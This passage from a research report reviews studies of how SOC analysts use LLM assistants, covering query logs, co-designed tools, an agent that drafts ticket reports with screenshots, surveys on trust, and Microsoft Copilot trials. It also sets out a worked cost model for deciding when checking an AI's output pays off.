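Only 11 conversations had more than ten queries, and the longest had 37 over 12 days. Some long conversations resembled an investigation, with an analyst asking about a file, then about a command, then whether the activity was a threat, and finally for a summary of the answer. These conversations were rare, and they were the closest in the log to the chain of questions that the freight analyst would ask about a domain.

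Over the ten months, the number of analysts using GPT-4 rose from four in May 2023, when the pilot had just begun, to 18 in July and 25 in February 2024, the highest month. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in summer 2023 to more than 30 in January and February 2024. By early 2024 most queries came from returning users, which suggests that they had found some use for it and were not just curious.

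A small group accounted for much of this growth. Singh and colleagues grouped the analysts by number of queries and found 34 light users, ten moderate users and one person who sent roughly 600 queries, between a sixth and a fifth of the total. The more active users also differed in the help they asked for. One moderate user asked almost entirely for help with text, and two others asked mostly for help with code. Because a few people's habits might have skewed the task shares, the researchers recalculated them without the most active analyst and then without the ten most active. Commands and text remained the two largest tasks each time.

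Thirteen of the light users stopped using GPT-4 within two months. Nine of them showed no sign of frustration in the log and may have had no further need for the model. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another right after GPT-4 refused a request. Others ran into errors but kept using it for months.

eSentire would count as one "yes" in a survey, even though most of the people who tried its assistant hardly used it. The 45 were also volunteers who had answered an announcement on the company's chat system, so even 25 active users out of 45 says nothing about the share of the whole SOC.

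### How often analysts asked for a verdict

In about 4% of all queries, analysts asked GPT-4 for a classification, such as whether a file was malicious. Among queries about commands, the share was 3%, and all of those came from seven people. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and context and preferred to decide for themselves. They recommend building assistants that present evidence for and against a conclusion without giving a verdict.

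The 4% is a reliable count of how analysts phrased their requests, but a much less reliable measure of who made the decision. When an analyst asked only what a command did, GPT-4 often also inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who read that a command "is trying to log in without a password" had received something close to a verdict without asking for one. The researchers did not classify GPT-4's answers and had no record of what the analysts did next, so the log can't show whether an analyst copied GPT-4's view straight into a ticket or ignored it.

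Another, simpler explanation for the low figure is that GPT-4 could not see the customer's network or the other alerts from that day, so it was poorly placed to say whether an event was an attack. Sensible analysts would rarely have asked it to, whether or not they wanted to keep such decisions for themselves.

The log also can't be used to pick out queries from threat intelligence staff, because eSentire anonymised the data before sharing it and the researchers report no results by role. The participants were 24 first-level SOC analysts, four second-level analysts, seven senior analysts, six threat analysts, three associates and one incident handler. The paper's table of roles lists collecting threat intelligence and attributing attacks as the incident handler's duties, and running the response to major incidents as the threat analysts' duty, but these two descriptions were almost certainly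 swapped by mistake. If so, six of the 45 participants had threat intelligence duties, rather than the one shown in the table.

The analysts also used an early model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the study did not measure whether its answers were right or saved time. The log is good evidence that SOC analysts with a plain chatbot will use it for small reading and writing tasks, but it doesn't show how they would use a tool that runs searches and drafts the whole report.

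### Six months in a company's SOC

The next two studies followed tools of that kind. In both, doctoral students joined a SOC, did some of its work and built assistants for their coworkers.

For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two students in the SOC of a multinational company for the second half of 2025. The 18 participants included SOC analysts, the SOC director, the chief information security officer and staff from neighbouring teams, such as those who test the company's defences. The paper mentions no threat intelligence analysts among them. Everyone worked remotely, so the students observed by video call and screen sharing. They spent much of the first month getting to know people. A well-connected insider vouched for them, and mentioning this person's name was sometimes enough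 to get a request approved.

The company's early experience of AI came largely from features that its security vendor had added to existing products. One feature wrote the search queries that analysts need to find events in the company's logs. This addressed a real problem, because the query languages are awkward. But analysts had already found that the feature had little information about the company's own logs and could write only queries that resembled the examples in the vendor's public documentation.

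The students built three tools and later put them behind a single chat interface, because analysts didn't want yet another set of separate pages:

- The query builder took a request in plain language, retrieved the three most relevant examples from a stored collection and gave them to the model as a guide.
- The root cause tool turned the records of an incident into a report on what had happened and why, with suggested countermeasures and ATT&CK techniques. Its instructions told the model to write "Not available in provided data" when a detail was missing.
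- The asset discovery tool looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the vendor's security platform and drafted emails to their owners.

All three ran on the company's own infrastructure, which mattered because company policy barred analysts from putting alerts into ChatGPT. One participant said in-house tools would help for that reason. eSentire's pilot had a similar restriction, which limited what analysts could ask.

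The first version of the query builder did badly. The students had filled its collection with examples from the vendor's website and added only one of their own, based on an investigation of failed logins. The tool wrote decent queries for requests similar to that example but worse ones for other requests. It also had no proper way to take in the alert an analyst was working on, so it filled fields such as a username or an address with generic or invented values. Analysts had to correct these by hand or write the details into the prompt. They complained that both the tool and the vendor's product disrupted their work.

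The students then added a separate box for log data, so that analysts no longer had to mix it into the request. They also set out to add queries from the analysts' own investigations to the collection. This stalled at first because the analysts were too busy to write examples down, but it went ahead after the students took a template to the SOC director and the analysts were told to contribute. Analysts then said that they used the tool more and that it interfered less with their work. One preferred it to the vendor's query builder, and another liked that each analyst's examples would help the others.

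The root cause tool went through similar rounds of trial and correction on real incidents. A new recruit reported using it regularly and starting investigations with it. The asset discovery tool was less successful. It needed to query internal systems by itself to be useful, but the company's AI governance team had approved only a model that worked with the data on its own server. The students wrote a proposal with the necessary safeguards, but the company had not approved it when the study ended. Analysts still had to give the tool data by hand, which removed much of the benefit.

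Hahn and colleagues attribute the change from scepticism to acceptance to the joint design work, which built analysts' knowledge of their jobs into the tools. Several details support this. The model was small (Mistral 7B, on a share of one graphics processor), so its capability alone probably doesn't explain the change, and complaints eased once the tool had the right examples and input. But other factors may also have contributed: an influential colleague backed the project, the director became involved, and two helpful people were on hand to fix whatever annoyed the analysts, none of which a company gets when it buys a finished product.

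The evidence for lasting use is also thin. It comes only from follow-up conversations in which analysts told the tools' developers that they still used the tools, and the paper gives no count of queries or users. One analyst described using a tool when needed for unfamiliar things, but not every day, which is probably typical. The pattern is much like the one in eSentire's log, where analysts used a generic chatbot and nobody had redesigned anything. Analysts don't seem to need a custom-made assistant to ask occasional questions, but making an assistant part of routine work appears to be harder.

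### An agent in a university's SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied that harder case with access to logs. Two of the researchers had also worked on the company study, so the two papers share an outlook and a method. They studied the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts are students who work 10 to 20 hours a week. The analysts handle tickets, each of which records an alert and an analyst's conclusion about it. Two doctoral students joined as first-level analysts during about 14 months of fieldwork.

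While working through the queue, they noticed that they spent little of their time on judgement and most of it copying addresses from one browser tab, pasting them into another and waiting. They built an agent, the Companion, to do this part. Given a ticket, it checks the outside address with threat intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted that address, finds which device held the machine's address at the time and looks up the owner. Then it drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment and a recommendation. It can only read data, so it cannot block anything or close a ticket. The models it uses run inside the university.

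From 29 April 2026, analysts with at least six months' experience could choose to use the Companion, but hardly anyone did. In the first four weeks, it handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets. The Companion's drafts gave the results of each lookup as text, and analysts would not put their names to it even when it was correct. One analyst repeated every lookup by hand, so the tool saved no time.

Analysts had always attached screenshots of the threat intelligence services and log searches to their own reports, so the researchers made the software do the same. Whenever the agent looked something up, a hidden browser opened the corresponding page and added a screenshot to the draft. The model could have invented a sentence about a domain's bad reputation, but it could not produce images, so a screenshot of the reputation service's page had to come from the service. The first ticket with screenshots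 dates from 28 May. Over the last four weeks of reported figures, which run into August, the Companion handled 47.9% of tickets, with a peak of 65.4% in one week.

A survey that asked this SOC in May and again in August whether it used AI would have recorded the same answer twice.

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopted the Companion because they could verify its output quickly. The timing is consistent with this, as is the fact that analysts kept at least some of the pictures on 90% of tickets after the change. But only three tickets date from before the change, which is too few to compare drafts from before and after. The researchers also introduced a new report layout in July, and use rose further after that. The weekly figures also depend on who was on shift, because three people accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets that the researchers examined in detail.

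### What analysts kept and what they changed

The researchers compared the Companion's draft with the report the analyst filed for each of those 108 tickets, which run to the end of July. Analysts kept all or part of the draft's text on 98 tickets, or 91%. They agreed with its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) on 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%.

Few analysts edited heavily. They kept at least 95% of the draft on more than half of the tickets, and less than 75% on about a quarter. The lowest percentages generally mean that the analyst started again, since two independent reports on the same incident share about half of their words. When analysts removed a recommendation, they usually kept the investigation that led to it. They did this on 34 tickets and filed each one with no action recommended. No analyst recommended more action than the Companion had.

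Many of the disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved one service, which lets people reach their own computer from outside through an encrypted tunnel. Attackers use such tunnels, but students do too, and on a university network innocent use is far more common. The analysts knew this, but the Companion had no tool for finding it out.

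On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the draft's statement of uncertainty before they filed the report. This can be reasonable in a SOC, because somebody has to close the ticket and the analyst often knows more than the draft contains. In a threat intelligence report, the same edit would change the finding, even if the analyst only meant to make the draft read better. The head of security at the freight company needs to know whether the attackers will "likely" or "almost certainly" return.

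On seven tickets, the Companion called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers regard six of these as matters of judgement. Five of the disagreements were about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the alert matched a known attack pattern. The seventh was a plain mistake that threat intelligence analysts will recognise. A university computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own network address. Some password-stealing malware uses such websites, and the alert linked to a page about one example as background. The Companion treated the example as something present on the computer, named the malware and wrote that the traffic matched its behaviour, although it had also reported that it could find no matching activity on the machine.

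The Companion also invented an indicator once. The alert concerned a pattern in domain names, and the draft named a specific domain that fitted the pattern but appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real domain, so the analyst discovered the error only by asking where the domain had come from. The Companion also called tools incorrectly on two tickets, but those failures were visible in the record.

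Questions like that one were uncommon. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the Companion no messages after the opening request. Analysts preferred to change its standing instructions, which they could edit and save under their own names, to specify things like which source to check first, when to drop a line of inquiry or how the report should look. A median of 98.2% of the draft survived on the 55 tickets where the Companion followed an analyst's own instructions, compared with 69.8% on the 38 tickets that used the original instructions. Part of this gap may arise because analysts who write instructions probably like the tool already, and because instructions that produce an analyst's preferred layout leave less to edit.

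All three main users said the Companion saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues estimate that it saved 30% to 50% per ticket. The measurements support this only loosely. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, having earlier guessed 15 minutes for ordinary manual work. Another took 9.9 minutes, against a guess of 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes that analyst had estimated for a routine ticket but within the 20 to 30 minutes estimated for a complex one. Nobody had timed the manual work, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, so controlled trials are a better basis for judging speed.

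No one reworked the tickets independently to check whether the accepted drafts were right. The analysts read the Companion's reasoning before reaching their own verdicts, so their agreement with it isn't independent evidence of its accuracy. Towards the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues saw enough corrections to believe that the analysts remained careful, but they note that the SOC had never officially approved the tool and that analysts used it at their own risk. They expect that formal approval by management could change how much analysts trust it.

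## Which outputs analysts trust, and why

Analysts at the university SOC kept the Companion's text far more often than its verdict. Security staff elsewhere similarly say they welcome help with reading and writing but want to make the important decisions themselves. Most of the reasons they give concern how long an answer takes to check or how likely the checker is to miss a mistake.

Interviews and surveys mainly measure trust, which is an attitude. They reveal less about reliance, which is what an analyst does with an output. For example, an analyst can distrust an assistant and still paste its summary into a report.

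### Fifteen uses, rated by SOC staff

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews were held by video call with a shared online whiteboard and lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed every use they could think of for a language model in a SOC and placed each one on a grid by impact and feasibility. Then they drew an ideal workflow and argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five known risks of language models that the interviewer presented.

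The researchers sorted the answers into 15 uses in six areas. The table lists the 14 that the paper discusses individually.

| Area | Uses | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing tools and scripts; writing detection rules | Good for a first draft of code; rules need knowledge of the customer's systems |
| Detection | Spotting anomalies in logs; spotting phishing | Low feasibility for anomalies; more hope for phishing |
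| Incident analysis | Sorting alerts; analysing malware; hunting for intruders | Help welcome, but most wanted a person to decide |
| Incident response | Planning; taking action; writing reports | High impact and feasibility for reports; split on automatic action |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | Useful, but most saw only a modest benefit |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat intelligence; explaining unfamiliar data; training new staff | Almost all found threat intelligence summaries helpful |

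The finding most relevant to this report is the strong support for threat intelligence summaries. One security chief said that the daily volume of threat intelligence was impossible to process by hand. Another thought summarising it was straightforward because models are designed to generate language. As managers, they can tell whether a summary is clear and short, but they can't tell what the model left out without reading the original reports. Their enthusiasm is therefore good evidence that busy readers find summaries useful, but much weaker evidence that the summaries are accurate.

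Incident reports also scored well because analysts find them tedious to write. At the time of the interview, one engineer's SOC was testing a model to write them but doubted that the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the SOC had put the model into regular use.

Most participants rejected language models for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One red teamer said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." They also doubted that a model could make sense of malware with deliberately scrambled code. eSentire's analysts were already asking GPT-4 to explain attackers' commands in 2023, so the participants presumably had much harder code in mind. Their doubt was an opinion, as the interviews did not test any model.

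Opinions on automatic action depended partly on whether someone could undo it. One analyst argued that acting late was riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another considered automatic action too dangerous. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within a short time.

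The ratings combine experience and guesswork. Thurner and colleagues marked a use as experience-based if at least one participant had tried it, even if everyone else was imagining it, and the paper's reviewers criticised this. The study included only people who had used language models, and asking them to design an ideal workflow around one may have made them more positive. Their reluctance about core decisions is more telling because they already used the technology.

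### Why they wanted to decide for themselves

The most common complaint was that models lacked context. A SOC manager described one that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Without the backup schedule, large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like theft.

A language-model assistant can miss an explanation that depends on facts nobody has written down. Suppose three freight companies receive the same fake invoice, and all three buy their booking software from a supplier whose customer list the attackers stole. The stolen list would explain the shared invoice better than an interest in the freight industry would. An analyst who knows the industry might think of this, but an assistant that sees only the three incident reports has no reason to.

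About half of Thurner and colleagues' participants blamed this on their own organisations, saying that their security products didn't work well together, so the right data never reached the model. The researchers caution that their participants were experts in SOCs, not in language models, and may have misjudged the cause. The cause matters to anyone deciding what to buy, because a more capable model won't help if it doesn't receive the right data.

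Participants also found the answers too generic. An engineer who used a model to write detection rules said it mixed up the products involved. Several participants wanted tools built for security, and one security chief praised the query-writing tool in the company's log software. But a product built for security can still be too generic for an individual customer.

Many participants couldn't tell how a model had reached its conclusion, and wanted to see its reasoning and sources to check them. An analyst at the university SOC also asked to see "the pathway" to the Companion's conclusions. Others pointed out that a model's explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

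Some expected models to fail whenever an attack was new. One engineer gave the example of a sophisticated group that uses its own tools, which are absent from training data because nobody has seen them before. This would be a serious weakness in threat intelligence, where the unusual cases are often the ones that lead a head of security to ask for a report.

If a model had to make mistakes, most participants preferred false alarms to missed attacks, because an analyst can examine and dismiss a false alarm but has no reason to look for an attack the model missed. That preference doesn't apply to attribution. An assistant that favoured false alarms would name a suspect more often, but the cautious choice is usually to leave the activity cluster unattributed until the evidence improves.

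### The same preference in earlier and wider interviews

Security managers were making a similar distinction before most of today's products existed. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts at 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024. Sixteen were chief information security officers, and the group averaged 15 years in the field. They wanted AI to gather information, summarise documents and draft policies, but preferred that people handle strategy, crisis communication and decisions that depended on the organisation's circumstances.

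Most of the analysts said they trusted AI, often with conditions, and seven said they didn't. One summed up the approach as "never trust, and verify". How much freedom they would give an AI tool depended on its track record, how clearly it showed how it reached its answers, how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone could reverse it. They were more willing to let the tool act alone if an attack would do serious damage and the tool's response was easy to undo.

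By that standard, an assistant should have little freedom in attributing attacks. The freight analyst can correct an internal draft in a minute, but once her company has told its customers, insurers and the police that a particular gang was responsible, a correction may not reach everyone who acted on the claim.

A more recent study covers a wider range of security jobs. *Perceptions, Barriers, and Integration of LLMs Across the Cybersecurity Workforce*, by Yong Wong, Luo and Mazurek, described plans to interview professionals about their daily use of language models. The project seems to have grown into a study by the same three researchers and three others, who interviewed 28 professionals at 26 organisations. Banstola and colleagues summarise those interviews together with a separate study of Reddit discussions. Both studies found substantial use alongside concerns about reliability, verification,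 data leakage and guidance from employers. The summary doesn't break trust down by task, but it suggests that the worry about checking outputs extends beyond SOCs.

### What the surveys measured

Surveys reach many more people than interviews do, but their questions leave more room for interpretation. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports the answers of 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations were using AI or planning to. The security company Backslash sponsored the survey, which appeared in July 2026. Respondents could select several areas in which they were confident in AI's security decisions without human interaction.

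| Task | Respondents confident without human review |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritisation | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert sorting and prioritisation | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

None of the six tasks was selected by half of the respondents, who chose about two each on average. Bromiley attributes the ranking to AI handling structured classification better than new situations that depend on context. That fits what Thurner and colleagues heard about missing context. It's less clear that "threat classification" includes anything like attribution. A respondent may have been thinking of a tool that labels a file as ransomware, which is much easier than identifying who sent it.

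Many of the same respondents had seen AI make mistakes. Sixty-three per cent reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The share of organisations using AI for security also rose, from 50% to 78%, so the increase in reported shortcomings need not mean that the tools got worse. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past 12 months, and 22% said this had happened more than ten times.

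These counts are hard to convert into an error rate, because ten mistakes would be a poor result from 50 investigations but an excellent one from 50,000 alerts. Respondents could also count only the mistakes they had noticed, so some of the 32% who answered "never" may have missed them. Only 25% tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught. Without that figure, a team's confidence depends heavily on which errors it happened to notice.

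Security teams use AI for difficult work despite low confidence in it. Investigating incidents was the most common use in Bromiley's survey, at 47%, although Thurner and colleagues' participants considered incident analysis among the less feasible uses. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because "AI" in the survey covers more than language models and its respondents ranged from SOC analysts to security architects. Still, a team can use AI in an investigation without letting it decide the outcome.

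Recorded Future's *Beyond the Hype* reports that a much higher share of respondents, 86%, trust AI-generated output. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, including AI features, and ran the survey itself with a company called UserEvidence. It describes the respondents as more than 520 "security leaders". The survey is unusually relevant because it concerns threat intelligence specifically, but leaders may not be the people who check the output.

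Leaders and staff can also see the same thing differently. In a separate part of Bromiley's survey, 50% of 57 senior leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the main group. The sample of leaders is small, so chance could account for much of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat leaders' answers as a report of what analysts think.

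The bigger problem is that Recorded Future's announcement doesn't define "trust" or include the survey question. A respondent might trust a summary enough to decide whether the full report is worth reading, or enough to send it to the board unread. The most common uses in the survey were summarising reports, scoring threats and recommending actions, and one percentage can't show whether people trusted all three equally. The announcement also doesn't explain how the companies found their respondents. If many were Recorded Future's customers, they had already decided that its products were worth paying for.

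The 86% and Bromiley's 49% could therefore both be accurate, even for the same people. An analyst may trust an assistant in general and still refuse to let it classify a threat without review. Bromiley's question is more useful to a team setting rules on review because it is about a specific task done with no person involved.

### The cost of checking

Much of this pattern makes sense if analysts are weighing the time an assistant saves against the time and risk it adds. Banstola and colleagues put the basic point simply: an assistant defeats its purpose if checking its work takes longer than doing the job by hand. A fuller comparison also has to include the mistakes that get through. Using an assistant pays when

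drafting time + checking time + (error rate × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error)

is less than

manual time + (manual error rate × cost of a missed error).

The manual error rate includes only errors that remain in the finished work. Checking time includes correcting any errors the analyst finds. The harm from a missed error is measured as the time other people lose because of it. All times are in minutes.

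Suppose the freight analyst needs a summary of a vendor's report on the malware and must separately judge whether the extortion gang carried out the attack. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Summary | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant drafts the answer | 2 min | 5 min |
| Analyst checks it | 10 min | 200 min |
| Drafts with a significant error | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those errors she misses | 30% | 40% |
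| Cost of a missed error | 120 min | 2,000 min |
| **Total with the assistant** | **15.6 min** | **445 min** |
| Doing the work by hand | 40 min | 240 min |
| Errors left in manual work | 2% | 5% |
| **Total by hand** | **42.4 min** | **340 min** |

For the summary, the calculation gives 2 + 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 120 = 15.6 minutes with the assistant and 40 + 0.02 × 120 = 42.4 minutes by hand, a saving of almost 27 minutes. Using the assistant leaves slightly more errors, 3% instead of 2%, but they waste little time, and she can check the draft quickly because she has the original report in front of her.

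For the attribution, the total is 5 + 200 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 445 minutes with the assistant and 240 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 340 by hand. Checking takes nearly as long as doing the work because she has to do most of the same work, including reading the evidence, finding out who else rents the malware and testing other explanations. The assistant still looks faster if she counts only her own time, at 205 minutes instead of 240. But it raises the share of attributions that are wrong when they reach the reader from 5% to 12%, and each wrong one takes up about 33 hours of other people's time.

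The reasons Thurner and colleagues' participants gave fit this comparison. Missing context raises the error rate, and unclear reasoning makes the output slower to check. The analyst who investigated an incident can check a report on it quickly because they already know what it should contain. By contrast, if a model finds no attack in a day's logs, someone would have to search the logs again to confirm that.

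Analysts may keep decisions for themselves because checking an AI's output takes time and effort, but also because they enjoy making decisions or will take the blame for them. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools* describes a study in which nine in ten cybersecurity professionals had seen an AI recommendation lead to an incorrect outcome, and half said their organisation holds human decision-makers ultimately accountable. Those under more stress were also more likely to spend longer deciding when to trust an AI's output, and that time should count as part of checking.

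### Which assumptions matter

With the other figures unchanged, the assistant remains the better choice for the summary unless the loss from a missed error exceeds 2,800 minutes. The result for attribution depends much more on the size of that loss. If a wrong answer lost less than 500 minutes, the assistant would be the better choice there too. The loss might be that small for a tentative note to a colleague, but probably not for a report that leads the company to close its booking system for a weekend.

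The figures can also help predict when people will stop checking. If the analyst sent the summary without looking at it, the total would be 2 + 0.1 × 120 = 14 minutes, slightly less than the 15.6 with a check. Checking becomes worthwhile only when a missed error would waste more than about 143 minutes. She may not know whether it would, because a summary written for a colleague can later end up in a briefing for the board. She also saves the ten minutes herself, while an error mostly harms other people. For the attribution, skipping the check would raise the total from 445 to 605 minutes.

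Experience affects the share of errors that an analyst misses. Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, but others expected junior staff to benefit most. To reduce the risk of missed errors, Banstola and colleagues gave the Companion only to analysts whom the university SOC's managers considered experienced. In the example, a junior analyst who missed every error in the summary would still need less time than by hand, with a total of 24 minutes. If they missed 80% of the attribution errors, that task's total would rise to 685 minutes. Junior analysts would also be slower and less accurate by hand, so the comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of using the model for attribution, but it still suggests starting new staff on summaries.

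For the security chief who described the daily flood of threat intelligence, the alternative to an assistant's summary was usually leaving the material unread, because nobody had time for most of it. Even a flawed summary may be an improvement in that case. The main danger is omission, because an analyst can check a summary's claims against the report in ten minutes but may have to read the whole report to find what the summary left out.

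Faster models would save little time. If the assistant produced its attribution instantly, the total would fall only from 445 minutes to 440. Greater accuracy would help more. Halving the error rate from 30% to 15% would reduce the total to 325 minutes, slightly less than the 340 for manual work. But if the remaining errors were subtler and the analyst missed half of them instead of 40%, the total would be 355 minutes, which is longer than manual work takes.

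Making answers easier to check could help as much as making them more accurate. At the original error rates, the assistant would save time overall if checking an attribution took less than 95 minutes. The Companion's screenshots made SOC tickets quicker to check, but they would help less with attributions. A screenshot can prove that the gang once used a server, but the analyst still has to decide whether the gang was using it on the day of the attack.

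She can also divide the job. Suppose reading and summarising two vendor reports takes 80 of the 240 minutes of manual work. If she has the assistant write only those summaries, at 15.6 minutes each, and makes the attribution herself, the total falls from 340 minutes to about 291. That is better than doing everything by hand or asking the assistant for the whole answer, provided the summaries don't leave out a detail that would have changed her mind.

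## What experiments show about speed and accuracy

The freight example used invented figures for time and errors, but controlled trials have measured some of the real ones. Randomised trials assign the assistant to participants by chance, so the groups with and without it should differ in little else.

Microsoft, which sells Security Copilot, ran all of the product's trials described here. Its promotional sheet *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* presents one of them as "Gains you can get with Copilot". The researchers reported several unflattering results, which makes their work more credible, but Microsoft still chose the tasks and the scoring.

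### Novices and professionals

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals in the following months. The novices needed no security expertise to take part. The professionals worked in security operations for large companies through a staffing agency, and 110 of them had at least five years' experience. Half of each group used Microsoft Defender with Copilot built in, and the other half used Defender alone.

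All participants investigated two staged attacks, one involving ransomware and the other financial fraud from a hijacked mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, with five points available for each. They also wrote a summary. Microsoft's experts had listed 15 key facts it should contain, and a language model counted how many each person included.

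The table compares people with Copilot to people without it. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could plausibly explain (a p-value above 0.05).

| Task | Novices' score | Novices' time | Professionals' score | Professionals' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing scripts | +34% | −22% | +12% | −10%* |
| Facts of the incident | +25% | −17% | −1%* | −21% |
| Choosing a response | +43% | −19%* | +1%* | **+26%** |
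| Written summary | +80% | −29%* | +49% | −46% |
| Overall | +35% | −26% | +7% | −23% |

The overall score covers only the multiple-choice tasks. The time figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different figures for professionals, such as 22% overall and 39% for the summary.

The professionals' 7% gain in accuracy was two-thirds of a point out of 15, and they clearly improved on only one multiple-choice task, scripts. eSentire's analysts asked GPT-4 about commands more than about anything else, so they seem to have found the right use for it.

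Professionals took 26% longer to choose a response with Copilot and were no more accurate. Edelman and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loading delay, often of more than 20 seconds, on a task that professionals finished quickly anyway. Novices faced the same delay and were still slightly faster with Copilot, so the delay probably hurts most when people already know the answer.

Summary scores improved the most, but participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, so the scores partly measure Copilot's writing rather than the analyst's. The grading model also had no instruction to check for claims that the evidence didn't support, so a summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones would have got the same content score as one with just the seven correct facts.

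Surprisingly, novices included more of the 15 facts than professionals did, averaging 5.9 to the professionals' 4.7 without Copilot and 10.6 to 7.0 with it. The professionals probably understood the attack at least as well, but wrote shorter summaries or left out what they thought the reader didn't need. A head of security deciding whether to close a booking system might well prefer the professional's version.

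Participants liked Copilot, and 97% of the professionals wanted it for the next such task, but participants were poor at judging how much time it saved. Novices estimated a saving of 38 minutes on average, but the people without Copilot finished only five minutes later. Part of the gap arose because many people without Copilot gave up on hard questions. Even so, analysts' own estimates are a poor basis for calculating how much time a team saves.

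Edelman and colleagues don't name the model behind Copilot, but developers have since replaced every model from that period, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. The loading delay may be out of date too.

### How the trials compared speeds

Most of the time savings above are not simple differences on a stopwatch. Somebody who guesses can finish very quickly, so the researchers estimated how long the group without Copilot would have needed to do as well as the group with it:

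comparison time = *a* + *b* × (average score of the Copilot group)

Here *a* and *b* describe the straight line that best fits time against score among people without Copilot. Suppose those people averaged 60 minutes and 7 points, and each extra point was associated with four more minutes. If the Copilot group averaged 9 points, its time would be compared with 68 minutes instead of 60.

The method assumes, often wrongly, that a slower person who scored higher did so because of the extra time. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) found that on some questions, people who knew the answer replied quickly, while those who didn't searched for a long time and still got it wrong.

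For this trial, Microsoft recruited 181 people through a freelance marketplace to do IT administration tasks, such as working out why an employee couldn't log in. These tasks differ from threat intelligence work, but the trial compared types of question more closely than earlier trials had. On open questions, participants with Copilot reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts as those without it and took 61% less time. On multiple-choice questions about device policies, they took 25% longer and scored higher, though the difference in scores could have been due to chance. Most of the delay came on the first such question, presumably while they learned how to use Copilot. Without that question, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

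The pattern fits the professionals' results. Copilot helped most when people had to collect facts from several places and write them up, and least when they had to pick one answer from a short list. Threat intelligence analysts do a lot of collecting and writing, but attribution also involves choosing between a few candidates. Neither trial tested whether Copilot helps when that choice depends on weighing evidence.

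A quarter of the administrators without Copilot said they had used another AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. Bono and Xu deliberately allowed this to make the comparison realistic. The trial therefore measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had, which is what a buyer needs to know.

### Companies that adopted Copilot

Microsoft used its customers' records to study what happens when real incidents arrive all day, which a two-hour exercise can't show. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) covers 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024 at 89 organisations that had started to use Copilot and 88 that hadn't. The researchers matched each adopter with a non-adopter that had looked about equally likely to adopt, given its industry, country and number of Microsoft security licences.

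Before adoption, the adopters took an average of 58 minutes to resolve an incident and non-adopters took 53. Compared with the change among non-adopters, the adopters became about 3% slower in the first month and about 13% faster in the second, but chance could explain both results. By the third month, they were 30% faster on the same measure, which would bring 58 minutes down to about 40, while non-adopters had barely changed, at 52 minutes. The third month's result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

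A before-and-after comparison without the matched group would have been even weaker. If incidents became easier to resolve over the summer, every adopter would have appeared to improve. Easier incidents would have shortened the matched group's times too, so comparing the two groups accounts for this.

The study can't account for changes that happened only at the adopters. Suppose the freight company's SOC gets a larger budget and spends it on Copilot and two more analysts. Its incidents close faster, and the study's estimate of Copilot's effect includes whatever the new analysts contributed. In a randomised trial, some of the companies with new analysts would get Copilot and some wouldn't, so the effect of hiring would tend to cancel out. The paper gives the example of a budget increase, and adds that the companies that expect to benefit most are the most likely to buy, so the result would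 overstate the gain for everyone else even if Copilot had caused all of it.

Speed is also weak evidence of whether analysts closed the incidents correctly. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, tried to measure accuracy by counting how often someone reopened a closed incident. Three months after adoption, the likelihood of reopening had fallen by 68% at 378 adopters compared with similar organisations. This estimate excluded organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. When the researchers included them, the fall was only 19% and not statistically significant. Three other versions of the calculation gave falls of 70% to 74%, but none of those was statistically significant either.

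Even a solid fall in the reopening rate would be ambiguous, because an incident reopens only when somebody discovers that the first conclusion was wrong. The rate would also fall if analysts accepted a persuasive but mistaken summary and nobody looked again.

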